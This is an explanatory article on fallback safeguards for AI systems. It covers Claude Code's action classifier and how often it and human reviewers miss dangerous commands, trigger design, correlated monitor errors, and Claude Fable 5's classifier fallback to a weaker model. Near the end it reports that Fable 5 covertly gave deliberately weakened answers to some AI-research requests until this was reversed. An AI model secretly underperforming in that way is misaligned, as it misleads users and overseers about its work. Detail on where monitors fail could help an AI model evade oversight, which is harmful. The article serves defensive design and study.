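# Fallback layers in AI systems: choosing, testing and budgeting for backups that run only when the main defence fails

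## What a fallback layer is and how its quality is measured

A fallback layer is a safeguard that runs only when the primary defence fails or stops without reaching a result. The primary defence is the check that handles every case in normal operation, and the fallback layer is a different mechanism. Companies that run AI systems build fallback layers around their models, much as hospitals keep generators for power cuts. Fallback layers are part of defence in depth, the practice of putting several protections between a hazard and the harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that such protections usually all run at once, but they also see value in keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change.

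One example is a coding agent, an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a real computer, so it can delete files, publish data or change a live server. In Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, a second model called the classifier reviews the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The classifier is the monitor and the primary defence. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The user is then the fallback. The trigger is the signal or rule that hands a case from the primary defence to the fallback, in this case the limit on blocked actions. Each occasion on which the user has to judge an action is a demand. Researchers call the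 full set of such rules a control protocol, which sets the checks an action goes through and what happens when a check fails.

The same two layers can have a different trigger. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes a prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the driverless-car company Nuro, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a human reviewer. That reviewer faces a demand at roughly every tenth action, whereas a Claude Code user in auto mode may go a whole session without one. In both designs, if the monitor mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one, the action runs without triggering the fallback.

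Fallbacks for AI systems fall into four kinds, and Claude Code has something close to each, according to Anthropic's documentation of its permission modes. One is a backup monitor that takes over checking when the usual one is unavailable. Anthropic's servers review many Claude Code sessions, and where they don't, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier. Another is a weaker or more trusted model that takes over the work of a stronger one. The closest equivalent in Claude Code is the substitute that classifies actions when the usual model, Claude Sonnet 5, is unavailable. The third kind is a person, such as the user who starts getting approval prompts again. The fourth is safe mode, a reduced way of operating, such as stopping, pausing or refusing, that limits harm until someone deals with the fault. For example, Claude Code denies an action when the server gives no verdict on it.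 Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, which would let the action through.

Developers also run Claude Code from scripts, with nobody present to answer an approval prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the engineer John Hughes, describes a design that ends the process when it would otherwise ask for approval. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working, so the fallback in these runs is a kind of safe mode rather than a human reviewer.

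### Retry, failover and fallback

Software engineers distinguish fallback from retry and failover. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), by Jacob Gabrielson of Amazon Web Services, defines all three. A retry performs the failed activity again, immediately or after a delay. A proactive retry runs several attempts in parallel and uses the first to finish. Failover repeats the activity on a different copy of the same system. Fallback uses a different mechanism to get the same result. If a request to the classifier times out, sending it again is a retry, sending it to an identical classifier in another data centre is failover, and asking the user is fallback.

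Retries and failover help when a component breaks down, but they do little when a classifier is running normally and gets the answer wrong. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that identical copies of ordinary software have identical design faults, so an input that makes one copy fail will make the others fail too. A language model may give a different answer on a second run, but if it misreads a certain type of command, it will tend to misread it again. A user looking at the same command might catch the mistake. However, a second mechanism has bugs of its own and is usually slower or worse than the first.

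Gabrielson thinks fallback is mostly a bad idea. His article, which grew out of a 2006 internal document called *Modes Considered Harmful*, explains why Amazon's teams almost never use fallback. He argues that if the second mechanism were as good as the first, they would use it all the time. It must therefore be worse in some respect, and it runs just when other things are going wrong. He would rather put the effort into making the primary mechanism more reliable, though he grants that an airport needs whiteboards ready in case its display boards fail.

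That advice fits the services Gabrielson has in mind, which must answer in real time and whose failures mostly show up as errors. It applies less well to an agent that is about to delete a database, where waiting ten minutes for a person does little harm and the monitor still misses some cases after a lot of work on it. AWS itself now recommends that the tools AI agents depend on have a fallback chain from primary to secondary to degraded mode to manual escalation. Gabrielson's objections are probably more useful as a checklist for fallbacks than as a reason to go without one.

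### The failure rate that counts

Reliability engineers rate standby equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not do its job when called on. The ISO definition in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, includes both failures that occurred before the demand and failures due to the demand itself. If a fallback relies on alerting a human reviewer, an example of the first is alerts that have been going to a dead e-mail address since March, and an example of the second is a review queue that crashes when the alerts arrive.

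The figure also depends on what sort of demands turn up. Littlewood and colleagues call the probability distribution over all possible demands the demand profile. A program fails on some demands and not on others, and its probability of failure is the total probability of the ones it fails on, so a new profile gives a new figure with the program exactly as it was. For a fallback, the profile that matters consists of the cases the primary has failed on. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, use the word coverage for the probability that a checker flags a failure of the primary, given that the failure has occurred. One minus the coverage is the conditional failure probability, and that is the number to ask for:

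P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the primary has failed)

An ordinary test of the fallback measures something different, its failure rate over cases in general. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of 10,000 dangerous commands, which is 100, and the reviewer misses 5% in a test on dangerous commands of all sorts. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.05%, or 5 commands in 10,000 that get past both. But if the reviewer misses 40% of the 100 commands that the monitor missed, then 40 get through, which is 0.4%, eight times as many. A reviewer that missed all 100 would be worthless as a fallback, but it could still score 5% in its test, because a 5% rate means 500 misses in 10,000, and the monitor's 100 misses could all be among them.

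This arithmetic assumes that the trigger fires every time the monitor fails. If it fires only half the time, 50 commands never reach the reviewer and 20 of the other 50 get past it, so 70 get through rather than 40.

It takes surprisingly little overlap between two sets of errors to do this sort of damage. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, look at two AI checkers judging the same claims and write the rate at which both accept a false one as

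p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. The first term is the simple product and the second is what the correlation adds. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% for independent errors and can go as high as 5%. Putting the reviewer example into the formula (1%, 5% and a joint rate of 0.4%) gives a ρ of about 0.16. Across the pairs of open-weight models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the correlation between errors in the text outputs was about 0.25. Their models erred far more often than 1% of the time, and a correlation does not carry over neatly from one error rate to another, so 40% is not a forecast. It is not an extravagant assumption either.

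Wrongly assuming that layers fail independently causes a bigger error when there are more layers. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time.

Counts from Anthropic allow the comparison for a real monitor and real people. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. The same commands were also run through the classifier.

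| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Overall, the testers missed 86% of the commands. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, they missed 110, or 95%, though that figure rests on only six catches. Putting the testers behind the classifier would add little protection, cutting the share of dangerous commands that get through from 11.0% to 10.4%. Multiplying the separate miss rates gives 9.5%. That shortcut is only slightly off here, mainly because people who already miss 86% have little room to do worse. The testers were paid professionals working in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so someone called after a real alarm might look harder.

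A fallback's conditional rate depends on the primary defence as well as the fallback itself. Popov and Strigini show that the cases a checker faces depend on which primary it is paired with. If a company installs a better monitor, its reviewer gets a different and quite possibly harder set of cases, so the old rate no longer applies, even if the reviewer is the same person.

Measuring how often a fallback fails on the cases the main defence misses takes many tests. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence in a failure probability no worse than one in a thousand requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. By the same reasoning, showing that a fallback fails on no more than 5% of its demands takes about 90 demands without a failure. If the main defence is a monitor that misses 1% of dangerous commands, producing 90 misses takes about 9,000 dangerous commands, which makes it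 tempting to use the fallback's failure rate on ordinary tests instead.

### Why the two rates differ

A shared cause, a surge of calls, lack of practice, and tests in easy conditions can each push the conditional rate above the ordinary one.

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables both the primary defence and the fallback. For example, an outage that stops the classifier may also stop the chat tool that alerts the reviewer. Claude Code's substitute classifier has a related weakness, because in most sessions the substitute is the session's own model, so the model reviews actions it proposed itself.

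Two layers can also fail together with no component in common, because some cases are hard for anyone. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that if channel A fails on a demand, the demand was probably difficult, so channel B is more likely to fail on it too. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands therefore fail together more often than once in a million. Shared difficulty is enough to explain the reviewer example. Suppose one dangerous command in ten is hard. The monitor misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones, or 1% overall. The reviewer misses 40% of the hard ones and about 1% of the easy ones, or about 5% overall. Because the monitor misses only hard commands, the reviewer misses 40% of the commands that the monitor missed.

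Littlewood and Rushby wrote about conventional software, such as the protection system of a nuclear reactor. Language models may be more likely to fail together, perhaps because they learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors. Engineers in older fields quantify shared causes of failure with the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed fraction of a component's failures to causes that also affect its duplicate.

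A fallback can also fail because too many calls reach it at once. Whatever breaks the primary often breaks it for everybody at the same time, so a fallback that did well on one case at a time suddenly gets thousands. In Nuro's prototype, if the small model had failed and sent every action to people, their load would have risen tenfold. Volume alone makes people miss more. The testers in Anthropic's study blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Automated fallbacks are also at risk. Around 2001, one at Amazon overloaded a database and took down the company's whole retail site.

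Lack of practice is harder to anticipate. Gabrielson warns that a fallback may sit unused for months or years, while any bugs stay hidden and the engineers who wrote it forget how it works. Amazon's remedy is to run any essential backup as often as possible. Gabrielson is writing about code, but a reviewer who has not had a real alarm since joining the company is similarly out of practice with the instructions.

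Easy test conditions can hide all of these. Primaries fail because of overload, outages, attacks or unusual inputs, and switching the monitor off on a quiet afternoon to see whether the reviewer gets the alert reproduces none of them. With AI systems, the choice of test cases matters as much as the load, because the inputs a model meets in use can differ from those it was built or tested on, a problem called distribution shift. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, a figure Hughes calls "the honest number". The comparison is rough, since 17% of 52 is about nine actions and the two sets contain different kinds of danger. Those rates are for a primary defence, but a fallback tested only on synthetic cases could also look better than it is.

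## Deciding what triggers the fallback

A fallback can do nothing about a case that never reaches it. Suppose the trigger fires on a share t of the primary defence's failures, and the fallback gets a share f of the cases it receives wrong. The share of failures that still do harm is then

(1 − t) + t × f

With t = 0.5 and f = 0.4, as in the earlier reviewer example, that is 70%. A perfect reviewer would lower it to 50%, but a trigger that always fired would lower it to 40%, even with the old reviewer. Improving the trigger can therefore help more than improving the fallback.

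A high t is hard to get because the trigger has to work on the inputs that defeated the primary. A monitor may misclassify a dangerous command as harmless with high confidence, and then a trigger that relies on the monitor's confidence will not fire. The main question about any trigger is how much its signal depends on the component that has just failed.

### Timeouts and output checks

The simplest trigger is a timer. If the primary hasn't answered within, say, two seconds, the fallback takes over. A timer works however strange the input is, and it catches crashes, hangs and outages, but it doesn't catch wrong answers that arrive on time.

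Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, adds a check on the answer, using the example of sorting a list with two programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other, bubble sort, is slow but provably correct. The fast program runs first. It can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any, and a small verified routine then checks that the result is in order. If the time runs out or the check fails, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the list always comes out sorted, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

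A quick test can trigger the fallback when checking a result is much easier than producing it, as it is with sorting a list. Some AI tasks are like this, such as writing a formal proof that a computer can check. But most of what a monitor has to judge can't be checked so easily. For example, no quick test can settle whether a command goes beyond what the user wanted.

### Confidence thresholds

Where no such check exists, a common approach is to estimate how likely the primary is to be right and hand over the cases that fall below a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out where the threshold should be. Let p be the probability that the model is right, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c_ℓ the cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average and escalating costs c_ℓ, so the model should escalate whenever p is below

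τ* = 1 − c_ℓ / c_w

The threshold is 75% if a mistake costs four times as much as a review, and 99% if it costs a hundred times as much.

The formula treats the person's answer as correct. If the person gets a share r of the escalated cases wrong, escalating costs c_ℓ + r × c_w and the threshold falls to 1 − r − c_ℓ / c_w, so fewer cases should go to a less accurate reviewer. When a mistake costs a hundred times as much as a review, a reviewer who gets 40% of them wrong lowers the threshold from 99% to 59%.

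The formula also needs an accurate p, and language models are not good at estimating it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film ratings. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model was overconfident. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but its implied accuracy was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments.

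The models also differed in the level of risk at which they escalated. When given the likely accuracy of a prediction, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Swapping one model for another may therefore change a company's trigger threshold substantially, even if its code stays the same.

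Instructions help somewhat. Telling GPT-5-mini that a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, and giving it more room to reason, raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the cost calculation raised its share to 100%, even on a type of task left out of the training. Without the stated accuracy in the prompt, the fine-tuned model made up its own figure and its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but knowing p is hard. These models are small by current standards, but the same pattern is plausible for larger ones.

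Another method takes the threshold from known failures instead. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, has a neural network run a simulated local electricity grid, with a conventional optimisation program as the fallback. The trigger measures disagreement. Several versions of a second network each predict the range of results that the proposed action could lead to, and the uncertainty score for a state s of the grid is

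U(s) = (1/B) × Σ W₂(P_b, P*)²

Here P₁ to P_B are the B predicted distributions, P* is their average, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. U is zero if all the predictions agree.

To set the threshold, Zhang collects held-out states in which the controller does much worse than a reference policy, and computes U for each. The designer chooses a tolerable miss rate ε, and the threshold is the ε-quantile of those scores:

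τ = Q_ε({U(s) : s is a state where the controller does badly})

The optimiser takes over whenever U(s) ≥ τ. With ε at 10%, about a tenth of the known bad states score below τ, so the trigger misses them. The designer thus chooses the miss rate directly and must accept the resulting false-alarm rate.

In Zhang's simulations with ε at 10%, the fallback ran in 75.8% of the held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess penalty for breaking voltage and loading limits. With ε at 20%, it ran in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. A fallback that runs in three episodes out of four is closer to a second primary than to a standby. The 10% miss rate is also guaranteed only for the calibration states, which Zhang built from synthetic swings in demand, solar output and prices. Other kinds of problems could have a different miss rate.

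The method would also work for a monitor for AI agents if the monitor's developer has enough cases that it got wrong. Collecting these cases takes about as much work as measuring the fallback's conditional failure rate.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

Instead of asking whether the primary is sure, a trigger can ask whether the input resembles anything the primary learned from. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. The detector takes the model's internal representation of the input, Φ(x), and compares it with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the representations of the training data:

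D(x) = (Φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Φ(x) − μ)

Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training data hardly vary.

Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, use this distance to shift weight gradually from a model to a fallback. If p_f is the model's prediction, in the form of a probability distribution, and p₀ is a fallback distribution chosen in advance, the output is

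p(y|x) = T(x) × p_f(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) × p₀(y|x)

The trust weight T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and equals sigmoid(−g(D(x))), where g is a small neural network with only positive weights. Because its weights are positive, g never falls as D rises, so trust in the model never rises as inputs get stranger, and it approaches zero as D grows without bound.

For a numerical prediction f(x) with variance σ_f², and a fallback with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the mixture has

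mean = T f(x) + (1 − T) μ₀

variance = T σ_f² + (1 − T) σ₀² + T(1 − T)(f(x) − μ₀)²

Suppose the model predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the fallback predicts 4 with a standard deviation of 3, and T is 0.75. The combined prediction has a mean of 8.5 and a variance of 0.75 + 2.25 + 6.75 = 9.75, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.1. Most of the variance comes from the last term, the disagreement between the two predictions, and the combined prediction is less certain than either one alone.

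Ziomek and colleagues fit g on ordinary validation data that the model did not see in training, so they need no examples of unusual inputs. They can do this because some ordinary inputs are odder than others, and the model tends to do worse on them. Removing the oddest validation examples generally hurt performance under distribution shift much more than removing the same number at random.

The TrustMix experiments scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes and is better when lower. On corrupted face photographs, TrustMix reduced the median score from 8.36 to 1.57, while a rival method that used the same distance only to widen the model's error bars got 2.12. On product and hotel reviews from unfamiliar websites, the two methods scored about the same. TrustMix moves predictions towards p₀, so its results also depend heavily on whether p₀ is a good guess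 for unfamiliar inputs. By default, p₀ is just the mean and spread of the model's own predictions on the training data.

Blending works for forecasts and probabilities. But a coding agent either deletes a file or doesn't, so for actions the system has to switch to the fallback when the distance crosses a threshold.

One weakness of using it as a switch is that unusual inputs aren't always the ones the model gets wrong. In the TrustMix experiments, the rank correlation between the distance and the model's error was positive on every task, but it ranged from 0.49 for face photographs down to 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power. In Zhang's results, four standard novelty detectors distinguished abnormal grid conditions from normal ones about as well as the disagreement score did, but they were much worse at predicting how badly the controller would perform. Their rank correlation with its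 loss of performance was around −0.2, against 0.61 for disagreement.

Detectors face distribution shift too, because their designers train or tune them on certain kinds of trouble. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for a four-legged robot that uses a depth camera to see the ground ahead. When the images become unreliable, a gate cuts off the camera and the robot relies on its joint positions and body motion instead. The researchers trained the gate in simulation on blank frames, random noise and rectangular patches, then tested it on those and on two kinds of corruption absent from its training, stripes and ellipses that look like reflections.

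| Simulated corruption | AUROC | Corrupted moments caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.999 | 96.9% | 0.4% |
| Not seen in training | 0.995 | 76.0% | 0.3% |

AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random corrupted input as more suspicious than a random clean one, barely changed and stayed nearly perfect. However, the share of corrupted moments that the gate missed rose from 3.1% to 24%. The gate still ranked stripes as more suspicious than clean images, but many of their scores fell on the wrong side of the fixed 0.5 cut-off. Anyone buying or reviewing a trigger should therefore ask for the catch rate at the threshold in use, on kinds of failure that its designers left out of training.

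Wang and colleagues ran five trials on the real robot for each combination of corruption, speed and terrain, and most combinations had no failures. The worst case was motion blur on stairs, where the robot succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. Perhaps a blurred image looks too much like a good one, though five trials are too few to establish that.

In these experiments, the robot could partly learn to ignore bad images without an explicit gate to trigger the fallback. In simulation under heavy corruption, a version with no gate that had still learned to walk blind crossed 73% to 96% of the terrain segments, compared with 95% to 100% for the full system. A version whose training never included walking blind crossed none. Learning to do this without a trigger is possible only when one network contains both the primary behaviour and the fallback.

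### Classifier flags and rare harms

A developer can also train a classifier to recognise harmful cases directly and use its flag as the trigger. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers send some requests to a weaker model. This approach is difficult because harmful requests are usually rare.

Suppose a service gets 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The trigger catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly fires on 1% of the rest. It sends 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones to the fallback, so about one flagged request in 112 is harmful. The other ten harmful requests never reach the fallback.

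A better catch rate would hardly change that mix. Even if the trigger caught all 100 harmful requests, 99% of flagged requests would still be harmless. Lowering the false-alarm rate would change it more, but for half of the flagged requests to be harmful, that rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

How much the 9,999 false alarms matter depends on the fallback. A second automated check can handle them with little compute. A weaker model gives thousands of people a worse answer for no reason, and human reviewers have to go through thousands of cases that are almost all fine.

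The mix of requests also changes during an attack. If 10,000 of the million requests are harmful, the same trigger flags 9,000 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones. Nearly half of its flags are now correct, but it calls the fallback almost twice as often and misses 1,000 harmful requests. A developer who tests the trigger on only one mix learns little about how it will perform on the other.

The relevant catch rate, like the fallback's own failure rate, is the rate on requests that have already got past the primary defence. A classifier trained on the same examples as the primary may catch far fewer than 90% of those requests.

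### Letting the model choose

Many systems let the model trigger the fallback by adding an option such as "Other" or "Escalate" to the list it picks from. This seems like the most natural trigger, because a model that can interpret a request should also detect when none of the regular options fits.

In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models built for quick choices among fixed options, such as routing a customer's request to the right department. Each model got a text, a full list of categories and sixteen options, fifteen for single categories and one called "Other" for everything else. The models saw each text with two sets of options. The first set included the text's correct category. The second replaced only that category with a different one, so the right answer became "Other".

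The worst drop came from a model called Intern on TREC50, a set of questions sorted into 50 types. The researchers first had it classify 500 questions with all the categories available, and kept the 329 it got right. On those, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option, but only 23.1% of the time when it should have handed the question over by choosing "Other".

Even when the researchers supplied the correct category, the model JevK5 chose "Other" in only 71.1% of the cases that called for it, though it made no mistakes on regular options. The definition of "Other" in that test listed the categories it covered. When "Other" was instead defined as everything not covered by the remaining options, which is logically equivalent, the figure fell to 14.8%. Moving "Other" to a different position in the list could reverse which wording worked better. Larger models were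 better at choosing "Other", but the gap between the two wordings did not reliably shrink.

Kev, the best of the four models, got both versions right under both wordings for 80% of the texts on two of the datasets and 64% on TREC50. All four models had only about four billion parameters, so a frontier model may well do better. But developers tend to use small, fast models for routing.

Xie and colleagues also tried the choice between answering quickly and deferring to a stronger model. The prompt gave the expected quality of each answer, the extra cost c of the stronger model and a weight λ on cost, with the rule to defer whenever

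q_slow − λc > q_fast

The researchers changed only λ between the two versions of each question, so that deferring was right in one and wrong in the other. None of the four models got both versions of any question right, and two never deferred. When the prompt included the finished calculation, two of the four models got every pair right.

If the rule for triggering the fallback can be written down, it probably belongs in code rather than in the model. In one comparison, the model Intern only named the category, and ordinary code looked up whether that category had its own option or belonged under "Other". The share of questions Intern got right in both versions rose from 21.0% to 65.8%, and the wording of the rule no longer mattered. Lowering the threshold for choosing "Other" instead raised Intern's catch rate from 22.6% to 75.6%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 1.4% to 20.6%.

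In the examples so far, the decision to use the fallback comes at the start or end of a task. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers an agent that can hand over to a stronger model partway through its reasoning. At each step, the agent updates its estimate of whether it will succeed and weighs carrying on against stopping. Under certain assumptions about the evidence the agent receives, Shaikh proves that the best policy is to compare this estimate with a threshold that changes as the work goes on.

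### Switching while recovery is still possible

A trigger can be right and still fire too late, and the weaker the fallback, the earlier the trigger has to fire. A vehicle travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. If the fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres, so the trigger has to fire when the obstacle is twice as far away. Each half-second of delay in the trigger adds 10 metres.

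Sha's Simplex architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. The complex controller runs only as long as the simple one could still recover from the state the system is about to enter. The states from which the simple controller can recover form what control engineers call its region of attraction. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is new and complex, and the secondary one uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

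The rule can restrict the primary system as well as the trigger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless car in which a simple laser-based detector backs up the machine-learning system. Geometry guarantees that the detector will find an obstacle of a given height within a given distance. Because the fallback can't be relied on to trigger earlier, the primary has to keep to a speed from which the car can always stop within that distance. With a guaranteed range of 40 metres, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can go at 20 m/s, but one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² has to stay below about 14 m/s.

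Switching to the backup early means the better controller runs for less time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. Before each move, the decision module predicts where the move will take the robot and checks whether any of several backup controllers could recover from there. It considers only the upcoming curves, not every curve the robot might meet, which enlarges the region that counts as safe. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the time between control decisions. More elaborate checks may not finish in time, so a trigger needs a default in case it fails, such as a stored safe plan.

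Bansal and colleagues reduce the drawbacks of early switching in a different way. An earlier version of their system could only bring the car to a full stop. In the new version, the safety layer first sends the machine-learning system the limit its plan would break, and the system produces a second plan. The safety layer stops the car only if that plan fails too.

Blending the two controllers is smoother than switching between them, but Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. With hard switching, a system near the boundary can flip back and forth. Their remedy is to hand control back only once the robot is well inside the safe region. Similarly, the walking robot's gate shuts when its reliability score drops below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8. A monitor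 for AI agents that has just recovered from an outage could also have to run without errors for several minutes before it gets its traffic back.

Setting the trigger depends on knowing what the fallback can do. If the trigger assumes the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s², but they manage only 2.5 m/s² on a wet road, the car stops 40 metres too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second trigger that monitors uncertainty about the system itself, so the backup can also take over after certain physical failures.

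The idea that carries over best to AI agents is to base the trigger on whether the system could recover from an action. Sha points out that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but that running it is safe as long as the system would still be recoverable afterwards. A trigger for a coding agent can likewise check whether anyone could undo an action, without judging whether the action is a mistake. Edits to files under version control go ahead, while deleting the only copy of a database, publishing data or sending an e-mail goes to the fallback first. Because this trigger doesn't depend on the monitor's classification, it can fire on a dangerous command that the monitor has classified as safe.

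A trigger for an AI agent won't come with the guarantees that engineers can give for a car. No equation of motion describes a company's servers, and a hundred individually reversible steps may together do damage that nobody can undo. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that even for physical machines, engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use. An agent's trigger, like a machine's, also has to leave time for the fallback to respond. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to respond, the agent has to hold the action for ten minutes, or the trigger has to fire ten minutes before the action would run.

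## Falling back to a weaker or more trusted model

When a trigger fires, handing the request to another model is often the least disruptive choice, because the user still gets an answer. The largest public example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but with added classifiers that check for dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

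Unlike a hospital generator, Opus 4.8 takes over while the main system is still working. The concern is that Fable 5 would do the task too well. Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, but the company doesn't rely on that training alone where a mistake could help someone build a weapon.

### How a request gets from Fable to Opus

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's outputs). Anthropic deliberately made them broad. Most biology requests went to Opus 4.8 even if they looked harmless, partly because useful and dangerous work can be hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

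Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how fallback works in the company's apps. The classifiers check every request along with everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and memory, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. When a classifier blocks a request, Claude reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and it may then fall back again because the text that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation.

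Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may also block the request.

The default is different for developers who build on Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software calls the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the API responds to a flagged request with a refusal and a reason, unless the developer has opted in to the fallback. Opting in is easy to get wrong. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that there is no account-wide setting, so every request has to include the fallback. Features such as a retry button often build their own requests and leave it out. A developer could test the main chat window, see Opus answer as intended,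 and never notice that the retry button has no fallback.

If several agents share a job, only the one with the flagged request moves to Opus. If a classifier fires halfway through an answer, Opus can continue from what Fable has already written, so a single reply may contain text from both models. If Opus is overloaded, the request stays refused. Switching models in the middle of a long conversation costs money because the new model has to process the whole history again. At launch, Anthropic absorbed most of that cost by charging a tenth of the normal input price for the history. A company that runs its own models would have to pay for the extra computing itself.

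### False alarms and hidden limits

Users ran into false alarms. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" caused a switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers saw fallbacks more often. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

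These rates are for different mixes of work, and an average is not much use to someone who does only one kind of work. Suppose Fable gets 80% of tasks right and Opus gets 60%. If 8% of tasks fall back at random, the combined score is 0.92 × 80% + 0.08 × 60% = 78.4%, a drop few people would notice, but a biologist whose questions all fall back would get right answers to only 60% of them.

When a request seemed to be about developing the most advanced language models, Fable 5 at first gave a deliberately weakened answer itself, without notice, instead of passing the request to a second model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and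 the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage".

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after launch, so that such requests fell back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about biology did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, according to the company, can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

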